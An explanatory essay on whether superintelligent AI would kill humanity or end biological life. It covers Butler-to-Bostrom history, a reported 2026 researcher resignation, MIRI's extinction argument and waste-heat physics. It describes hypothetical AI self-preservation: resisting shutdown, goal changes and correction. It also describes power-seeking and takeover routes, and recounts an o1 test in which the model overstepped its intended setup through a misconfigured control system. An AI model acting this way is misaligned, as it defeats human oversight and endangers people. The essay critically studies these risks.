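# Would superintelligent AI replace biological life? The extinction scenario and the case for coexistence

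## What it would mean for machines to replace biological life

If machines replaced biological life, artificial intelligence would take control of the Earth and people would die out, perhaps along with most other living things. Writers have speculated about this since the 1860s. Some AI researchers now regard it as the likely result of building machines much more intelligent than people. Others expect people to survive a machine takeover, or to share the planet with the machines on decent terms. A few would welcome machine successors, and some sceptics doubt that AI could kill everyone.

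In this debate, superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion. Nobody has built one. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. A company might train a system to raise customer-satisfaction scores and end up with one that hides complaints. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power over the Earth against people's will.

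Machines would not need malice to replace biological life. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra resources and continued operation can help a system achieve many different goals, so it might seek them without hating anyone. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

Displacement, a broader term than takeover, means that machines come to hold the resources and control that living things now depend on, whether by seizing them or by outcompeting everyone else for them. Someone can predict displacement, or a takeover, without predicting any deaths. What happens to people and other species afterwards is a separate question, and at least four of the possible outcomes are bad.

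### Four outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three ways humanity could lose its future. All three concern only what happens to people, so a question about biological life needs a fourth category.

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that kills billions falls short of this if anyone survives.
- Irreversible collapse of civilization: people may still be alive, but they have lost for good the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization.
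- Permanent disempowerment: people lose any real influence over where civilization goes, together with every realistic means of getting it back. They might be numerous and rich all the same.
- The end of the biosphere: all or nearly all living things on Earth die.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some would adapt. To cause extinction, an AI that wrecked every government and power grid would still need some way to reach the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about permanence. A collapse that lasts for centuries might still end in recovery, so anyone who calls it irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

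Unlike the other outcomes, disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to systems that decide better than they do, until no institution remains through which they could change course. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people delegate constantly and suffer no lasting harm as long as they can revise the arrangement.

The outcomes also overlap, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people have a 90 per cent chance of escaping extinction and an 80 per cent chance of keeping their influence. Only living people have influence, so every future in which they keep it is one in which they escape extinction, and the chance of both is 80 per cent. Multiplying would give 72 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the multiplication for this sort of reason, since nobody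 has shown that the outcomes are independent.

The end of the biosphere would almost certainly kill all humans, since people eat other living things and breathe oxygen that plants and algae make. But if every person died tomorrow, most other species would survive, and many would do better. So even if AI killed every human, it would not follow that it would end biological life. That conclusion requires a separate mechanism that would also destroy other life, including forests and plankton.

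Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as the end of humanity's prospects, but they state that this is an assumption. Someone who thought that machine descendants could carry those prospects forward would need to define the categories differently.

### What machines need and what living things need

People could fear much of the same harm from a human dictator as from an AI takeover. But a dictator needs food, drinkable water, breathable air and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so however badly he treats his subjects, he has a selfish reason to preserve farmland and the atmosphere. Computers need electricity, cooling, and materials for circuits, buildings and spare parts. A solar panel can power them as well over bare rock as over a meadow. If machines ran the world for their own purposes, living things would lose the protection they get from even the worst human ruler's need to eat,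 drink and breathe.

Bolonkin (1999) took this contrast to an extreme in *The twenty-first century*, an article in the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*. He imagined an electronic being that needs no food, water or air and is unaffected by temperature, humidity or radiation. Small radioisotope batteries would power its brain for decades or centuries. Bolonkin expected such beings to excavate the entire surface of the Earth for minerals to build more of themselves. He thought people could not even hope to live as their pets, because the machines would settle in conditions where no air-breathing animal could survive.

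Bolonkin overstates how independent machines are. Electronics fail when they get too hot, and the radioisotope generators that power space probes each deliver a few hundred watts at most. He gives no figures for how much power an electronic brain would use, and *Kybernetes* published the piece without peer review. Even so, machines can work across a much wider range of conditions than animals can, and little that they need has to come from a living thing.

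For now, though, machines need people to mine ore, staff power stations and replace broken parts. An AI that killed everyone this year would soon stop working. Whether AI would replace biological life depends greatly on how long it needs people, and this was already an important issue in the earliest text on the subject.

### The idea from Butler to Bostrom

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, recounts that the Englishman Samuel Butler got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the Earth, and answered that people were building it. He argued that machines were evolving, with their usefulness to humans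 playing the role that natural selection plays among animals, and that over the ages people would become the inferior race.

Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, not to drive them extinct, and he thought people would probably be better off for it. Machines would treat people kindly, as farmers treat livestock, because they would need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. He allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, which could end this arrangement, but he thought the day remote and joked about courtship between steam engines. Despite describing the servitude as comfortable, he then called for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

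Alan Turing returned to the idea some ninety years later in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

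I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added an argument that is still central to the discussion. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and much of the later literature is about that condition.

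The roboticist Hans Moravec returned to evolution in *Mind Children* (1988), which described a coming "postbiological" world. He argued that culture had so far needed human bodies to carry it, but that sooner or later machines would manage their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, and culture could then evolve without human genes. Butler's reassurance fails under exactly that condition. Leithauser's review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*, described this prospect as a new branching in the tree of life, with an empire of inorganic life beside the organic one. That image allows for coexistence, but Moravec, who looked forward to this future, wrote that the human race would be "swept away".

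The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added dates and politics to the discussion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening one, and pointed to the different ways people treat animals. Vinge also doubted that anyone could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first.

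Bolonkin used the same argument six years later and drew a much darker conclusion. He warned of a danger, 20 to 30 years off, that would destroy all humanity and all biological life. But in the same article he says the machines would keep some people, animals and plants in zoos and small reservations, so some life would survive. He gives weak grounds for his prediction. He asserts a "law of increasing complexity" as a law of nature and claims that no higher mind has ever served a lower one. He also expected computers to match the human brain by the end of the twentieth century, and they did not.

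Failed predictions of this kind are common in the field. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) noted that forecasters had been placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. This did not reassure him, because past forecasts that came too early do not show that such machines are impossible. He was more struck that the pioneers of AI, who believed human-level machines were close, had mostly given no thought to the risks or to what would come after. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also changed the argument. Butler, Moravec and Bolonkin had all treated machine succession as the next stage of evolution, whereas Bostrom based his case on what a very capable system would do to pursue its goals, and on how easily those goals could leave no place for people. Most researchers now defend or attack his version.

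### September 2026

For most of this history the audience was small, but it grew abruptly on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

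By itself, Coxon's post is testimony about what his colleagues believe and gives no new reason to think they are right. It is fairly good testimony. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon had also left before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. However, he had been there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about where competitive pressure would lead, which is close to what Vinge had argued in 1993.

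The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, described his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. NDTV grouped him with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and called the scenario extreme and far from a consensus view. It also reported that he warned of human extinction "within the next decade", or by 2036, though his own deadline is around 2030. On 13 September, Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* opened by saying that suddenly everyone was talking about AI killing us.

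Coxon's sentence is about human extinction, and he made no claim about the biosphere. He later told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, but that describes a loss of control, which people might well survive. He told CNN that current models could break into computer systems and do a lot of damage to infrastructure, but were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on the scale that extinction would require. International Business Times explained that the fear is of a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

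## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case that AI will kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

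They think someone could in principle build a superintelligence that cares about people, but that nobody now knows how. The book's title overstates their certainty a little. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a reply to readers on the book's website, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near future.

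Many people who fear losing control of AI are less specific than Yudkowsky and Soares about what would follow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines an "extinction doctrine" whose holders expect either extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, so their argument, given below, needs an extra step.

1. Training an AI to solve hard problems produces a system that pursues goals persistently.
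2. The goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
3. Whatever the goals are, the system can achieve them better with more resources and more freedom of action.
4. A superintelligence can overcome human resistance.
5. A superintelligence that does not care about people will use up what they live on, and they will die.

If each of the five steps had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. To support a figure above 90 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 98 per cent on average, unless people could also die by some other route. Kraus (2025) regards the questions underneath the argument as still open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the law and security site Lawfare.

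### Persistent systems with unintended goals

MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Stockfish, the top chess program, never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness, and if the opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. MIRI argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world also require skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep going. On this account, early versions of ChatGPT seemed to have no particular goals for the same reason that they were bad at large engineering projects.

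Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of o1, its latest model at the time. The testers told o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had never started because of a fault in the test equipment. o1 searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that o1 had learned to notice errors, back up and try another way because OpenAI had reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. He thinks any training that produces good problem-solvers will also produce this habit.

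In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call tenacity "a property of moves that win" and deny that it is best seen as a property of a mind. A blogger objects in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* that this is backwards, because people read intent into a move after seeing it win. That may be true, but the chess engine Stockfish is just as hard to beat whether or not anyone attributes intent to it.

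The argument that the goals will be wrong starts from how developers make these systems. They run a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model behaves as they want, rather than writing goals into it, and afterwards they cannot tell from the numbers why it behaves that way. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which in effect trained humans for a single purpose, passing on their genes, but gave them tastes for sugar and fat. Those tastes led our ancestors to good food, but stopped doing so once people could manufacture sweets. MIRI expects a trained AI to end up with similar proxies, which match its developers' wishes during training and diverge from them once the AI has more options. The related paper *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals.

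MIRI thinks developers are far from having a method for putting any chosen goal into an AI, let alone a good one, so its concern differs from the old story of the genie who grants a wish too literally. Developers also cannot find out by testing whether an AI would seize power, because one that would and one that would not can behave identically for as long as neither has a real opportunity. The first informative test would be to give an AI that opportunity, and people might not survive it.

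The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily see its goals as silly and adopt better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, another of the book's online supplements, with a story about titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them, however boring the cubes were. Another mind could make the same calculations and act on them directly, without a family to feed. It might know enough ethics to get full marks in an exam without changing its goal of making cubes.

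The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Arbital's encyclopedia entry, *Orthogonality Thesis*, claims only that at least one such agent could exist, which is compatible with some designs ruling out some goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people wrongly move from this possibility to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the distinction. The case for wrong goals therefore has to rest on facts about training, where it relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. The analogy is suggestive, but developers examine their results and try again every day, which natural selection never did. MIRI replies that this correction reaches only the surface of a model's behaviour, and that nobody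 can yet check how deep it goes.

Bostrom's paper gave single, simple examples of unintended goals, such as counting grains of sand or making paperclips, and he thought such goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect perhaps millions of strange, tangled preferences. This would make the AI harder to predict, but also make it harder to rule out that one of those preferences concerns people.

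### Why almost any goal calls for power

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some of an AI's behavior can be predicted even if nobody can guess its goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they point out that drivers have many different destinations but almost all of them stop for fuel. The standard form of this idea is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

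He first argued that an agent with a goal for next year can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own life. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, because a later version with different goals would not pursue its present ones. MIRI adds that such an agent has reason to seek resources and control, and concludes that people who might shut the AI down or retrain it are obstacles to it in the same sense as a wall. Developers may therefore be unable to fix their mistakes, because an AI that becomes powerful before it has the right goals will resist correction.

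Bostrom worded his claim cautiously and listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others could inspect it and trust it to keep a bargain. An agent can also have a reason to seek power without seeking it. A burglar has a reason to rob the central bank but generally doesn't, because he would be caught. Predicting that a superintelligence would act on its reason requires assuming that it could take what it wanted with little loss or risk to itself, and that depends on how far it outmatches people.

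### Whether people could resist

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times as fast as people do. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. It concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, since experiments take time however quickly the experimenters think. But it expects a fast mind to work like engineers who design space probes, who plan and simulate at length because they can run few real tests.

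The comparison is decisive only if AI reaches that level before people have adapted to it. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one critic objected that MIRI's outlook depends heavily on a very fast takeoff, a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The critic thought that three years of working with near-human systems would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to analyse. This seems right, since three years would let researchers study real misaligned systems and perhaps enlist other systems to help. MIRI regards help from unaligned AIs as unsafe, but that claim needs a separate defence.

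An AI takeover might not require superintelligence. A post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes argues that human-level AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the post estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a workforce equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more machines. The estimate depends on one particular forecast of computing requirements. The post also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, so it addresses only whether they could win.

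Cold Takes counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain people. Defeat in this sense could leave people alive, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to expect that a victorious AI would kill everyone.

### Why it would not leave people alone

MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a building site. The builders clear it even though they don't hate it. Nearly any large project can use the land, air, water and sunlight that people live on. People are also, in Yudkowsky's words, "made of atoms which [the AI] can use for something else". MIRI thinks the waste and heat from rapid industrial expansion could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI never singled people out. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

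In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not count on surviving by being useful to a superintelligence, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. MIRI argues that gains from trade would protect people no better than they protected horses once cars arrived.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a separate reason that would apply even to an AI with no use for the Earth's materials. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could be a match for the first even if humanity were not. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to protect all its infrastructure from a future rival or to keep monitoring clever opponents who constantly try to evade it. He and Yudkowsky add in *Instrumental Convergence* that a young superintelligence might have to act before it was ready,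 because someone else might be close to finishing a competitor. A balance of power among machines would not remove the danger, because superintelligences that had agreed to share the available resources would have the same motive to prevent newcomers, each of which would require dividing the resources again.

The threat of a rival gives an AI good reason to take away people's advanced computers, but it is less clear that it gives good reason to kill them. A commenter under Soares's post pointed out that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses, and a negligible share of the resources the AI would own. During the takeover, guards might be scarce and time short, and killing people could then be the safest course. Once the AI had won, guarding people would take so few resources that even a slight wish to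 keep them alive would be reason enough to do it, though an AI with no such wish would still have no reason to.

### The Sun and the $77

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible answer that the solar system holds vastly more energy and material than Earth, so a superintelligence would have little reason to bother with one small planet. Yudkowsky wrote his piece about the Sun in reply to this argument.

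He supposes that the AI surrounds the Sun with energy collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth in daylight, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth is a disc about 6,400 kilometres in radius, seen from 150 million kilometres away, and its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give you $77 if you ask for it.

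Arnault does spend money on other people, which Yudkowsky does not deny. He argues that being rich does not lead anyone to pay for a goal he has no interest in, however little it costs. Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit "if he wanted to", and the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. Random generosity would not help much either, because if he gave away $77 at a time to anything at all, he would be broke after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

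Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that wanted people alive could sustain them without using the rest of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The size of the solar system therefore makes little difference to whether people would survive.

The analogy answers the claim that space is big, since size alone protects no one, but it does not show that the AI would refuse to leave the gap. For that, Yudkowsky relies on another premise, that the AI does not care about people at all, and this premise has to be almost exactly true. Leaving the gap would take one part in 2.2 billion of the AI's resources, so an AI willing to give up even a billionth of them to keep people alive would leave it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected to Soares on this ground, and they disagree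 largely about whether such a tiny amount of care is likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Their book includes a parable about alien birds that feel deeply that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. Humans don't share this feeling and spend none of their wealth on it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that at least one reader will now carry forty-one stones indoors to prove them wrong, because humans are willing to care a little about almost anything they hear of. They are only guessing that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and that AIs will not share it. Developers train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing, which could pass the quirk on to them.

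They then suppose they are wrong and an AI does spend a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They still expect it to go badly, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature would probably rid it of its crueller parasites if they could, and an AI that liked people might similarly want to change them. It might grant everyone's wishes, even if someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

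Most of these futures are dreadful, but in some of them people are alive. An AI that enforced the morals of the 2020s forever would permanently disempower humanity, not make it extinct. In the discussion below his post, Soares took a considerably weaker position than the title of his book suggests. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, though he would count replacing people with an improved copy as killing them. He also said he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied even a small future somewhere. He had not thought much about that question because he sees the rest of the universe as the great loss.

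### An easygoing superintelligence

Even an AI that cared nothing for people would be harmless to them if it wanted very little. If it needed only a few gigawatts, for example, it would have no reason to take the two-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that a superintelligence might want little and leave people alone. His first answer is that companies would keep building AIs until they got a more ambitious one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or a start-up would continue. The companies say they want to cure cancer and ageing, and he doubts that an AI with so little drive could do either. Similarly, some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. The only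 solution Yudkowsky sees is an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere.

He adds that easygoing people are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody has ever offered them the universe. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares describe asking people who claimed to have no great ambitions what they would do with a friendly and reliable genie, and whether they would at least consider getting rid of malaria.

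Their other answer is that laziness would not last. A very lazy person might well create a tireless servant if given the chance, since the servant would do all the work from then on. *Can we just make it lazy?* applies this point to satisficers, systems that aim for a good enough result and then stop. Nothing in a satisficer's goal rules out building a successor that aims for the maximum, or rewriting itself as one. An AI with many separate wants is harder still to satisfy, because even if it can fulfil all but one, that one may still give it a use for more energy.

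The commercial answer is a persuasive reason to expect diligent AIs, but not AIs that want the whole output of the Sun. Customers who pay for a cure for cancer want an AI that works on it tirelessly and then stops, and o1's persistence in the break-in test was in pursuit of a task somebody had set it. The servant argument shows that a lazy AI could build an ambitious one without acting against its own nature, but not that it would, since many harmless ways of getting the job done would satisfy it equally well.

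Yudkowsky and Soares say that these comparisons simplify their main reason, which is harder to convey. They report that in research so far, systems that push the world in some direction have repeatedly turned out to have a simpler and more stable structure than systems that push a little, stop, and never build anything that pushes harder. They predict that penalising an AI in training for overdoing things would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became able to reflect on itself and change itself. They offer no proof, so the argument relies on their experience. Developers could try this training on current systems, but success would not show that the restraint would last in a superintelligence.

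Easily satisfied AIs could still be useful in the meantime. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that developers give AIs things they turn out to want that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, so that they have less reason to cheat to get them. The AIs might then try less hard, which developers could measure. But according to the post, once AIs with unintended goals are vastly more powerful than humanity, they would still be at high risk of taking control, even if people could have satisfied them easily before.

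## How biological life would die if machines expanded without limit

Soares's argument about rivals does not apply to forests or plankton, which will never build a competing AI. A superintelligence that ended the biosphere would more likely do so as a side effect of construction. Its industry could overheat the planet, take over the habitats of living things, or block the sunlight that nearly all of them depend on. Industry would have to grow enormously to do any of these, and fairly simple physics can be used to estimate roughly how much.

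### Overheating the planet

Almost all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat. Computers turn practically all their electricity into heat, and the energy in a car's fuel ends up warming the engine, the air, the road and the brakes. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so if industry adds more, the surface warms until the planet radiates the extra heat too.

So far, the waste heat people add is tiny. The world used more than 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, or about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, over 6,000 times as much. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added.

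By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. If the planet absorbs sunlight P and industry adds heat Q, the surface temperature rises from T₀ to T, where

(T / T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q / P

The surface now averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. For a rise of 10 K,

Q / P = (298 / 288)⁴ − 1 ≈ 0.15

Industry would therefore have to release about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat, or 15 per cent of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. This is roughly 900 times the power people use now. Energy use would reach that level in slightly fewer than ten doublings, since ten would multiply it by 1,024.

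Conditions become deadly for large animals at a rise of about 10 K. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12 K would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people, and that many species would suffer heat stress above 10 K. They also cite simulations in which a rapid rise of 6 K causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. If industry keeps doubling, the choice of threshold makes little difference to the date. By the same formula, a rise of 6 K takes nine doublings, and a rise of 42 K, which Balbi and Lingam treat as a threat to the planet's liquid water, takes about twelve.

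The growth rate matters a great deal. World energy use rose by 1.7 per cent in 2025. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022), a comment in Nature Physics, uses 2.3 per cent a year, which is typical of the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that AI's electricity demand has lately grown by 15 per cent a year. Solar generation grew by 30 per cent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. The last row below is a hypothetical rate for machine-run factories that build more factories.

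| Growth per year | Example | Years until waste heat adds 10 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | All energy use in 2025 | about 400 |
| 2.3% | Energy use over the past century | about 300 |
| 15% | AI's electricity use in recent years | about 49 |
| 30% | Solar power in 2025 | about 26 |
| 100% | One doubling a year | about 10 |

Each row applies the growth rate to all the energy people use today, which makes the danger look closer than it is in the rows with faster growth. Nachtrieb and Smith do the same in calculating that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is roughly a sixth of all energy. If only AI's share grew at that rate, boiling would take about 40 years longer.

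Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He says his extrapolation is "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction", and expects growth to stop much earlier because the human population will level off and fossil fuels will run out. A level population would not hold back machines, because factories that can build other factories could multiply without a new generation of workers growing up first.

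MIRI's suggestion that industrial expansion could make the Earth uninhabitable within months is much harder to support on heat alone. To produce enough heat that quickly, industry would have to double about once a month, starting from everything people run today. The sea would also delay the warming. Even if all the extra 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts went into the top hundred metres of the ocean, that layer would take about two and a half years to warm by 10 K. This delay hardly matters over 300 years of growth, but it would add several months if industry doubled monthly.

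### What the simple model omits

The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle if its atmosphere responded to heat in a very simple way. In reality, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and clouds change too. Murphy treats the greenhouse effect as a fixed addition of 33 K, so in his version a 10 K rise needs 17 per cent extra heat rather than 15 per cent. Neither version includes water vapour feedback.

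With the feedback, the same heat could do far more damage. In *Climate sensitivity to ozone and its relevance on the habitability*, Gomez-Leal, Kaltenegger and colleagues (2019) used a global climate model to find when the Earth would enter a moist greenhouse, a state in which water vapour becomes abundant in the stratosphere and can slowly escape to space. The threshold was 1,572 watts of sunlight per square metre, about 15 per cent above today's 1,361. Simulations in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (2017) produced stable temperate climates with average temperatures up to 315 K and stable moist greenhouses from 330 K upwards, but nothing stable in between. So heat that adds 10 K in the simple model might add more than 40 K.

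Models give different thresholds for the worst case, a runaway greenhouse in which the oceans evaporate completely. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) puts the threshold at about 375 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe, or 10 per cent more than now. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that other models require an increase of more than 21 per cent, probably because they handle clouds differently. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, the Earth would reach either threshold in about 300 years, since even doubling the threshold adds only about 30 years.

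A moist greenhouse would not sterilise the planet quickly. At an average of 330 K (57 °C), forests and mammals would die, but some bacteria thrive above 80 °C. Even on the warmest planet classed as habitable in the 2017 simulations, at about 355 K (82 °C), the ocean would take around a billion years to escape into space. Industry would have to keep growing to kill the bacteria too.

Machines could shade the Earth to offset their own heat, but Abbot and Malani point out that this would not gain much time, because the heat keeps growing exponentially. By the simple formula, even if the machines blocked all sunlight, their heat could double only three more times before the surface was again 10 K too warm. Plants would have died in the dark by then.

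A bigger omission is the source of the energy. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about a year at 900 times present use. Machines would need a much larger source, such as fusion, to overheat the Earth in this way. The deuterium in seawater would last tens of millions of years at the same rate, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion plant.

### Taking the ground and burning what grows on it

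Machines that ran on sunlight collected at the Earth's surface would heat the planet much less. The Sun already warms the surface, so panels add heat only if they reflect less light than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even perfectly black panels would add heat equal to only about 30 per cent of the power they capture.

Solar panels take up a lot of space. A square metre of ground receives a little under 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and across the globe, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the efficiency of current solar cells at about 20 per cent. Panels covering an area the size of Spain could supply all the energy people use now. If energy use doubled ten times, the panels would cover the entire planet, including the oceans. More efficient panels would allow another doubling or two, but solar-powered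 machines would still deprive living things of light and land at about the stage when fusion-powered machines would overheat them.

Soares suggested in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might also burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalled from memory that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, and said he had not redone the calculation for years. It is easy to check roughly. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning biomass releases about 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon:

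5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 3.7 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J

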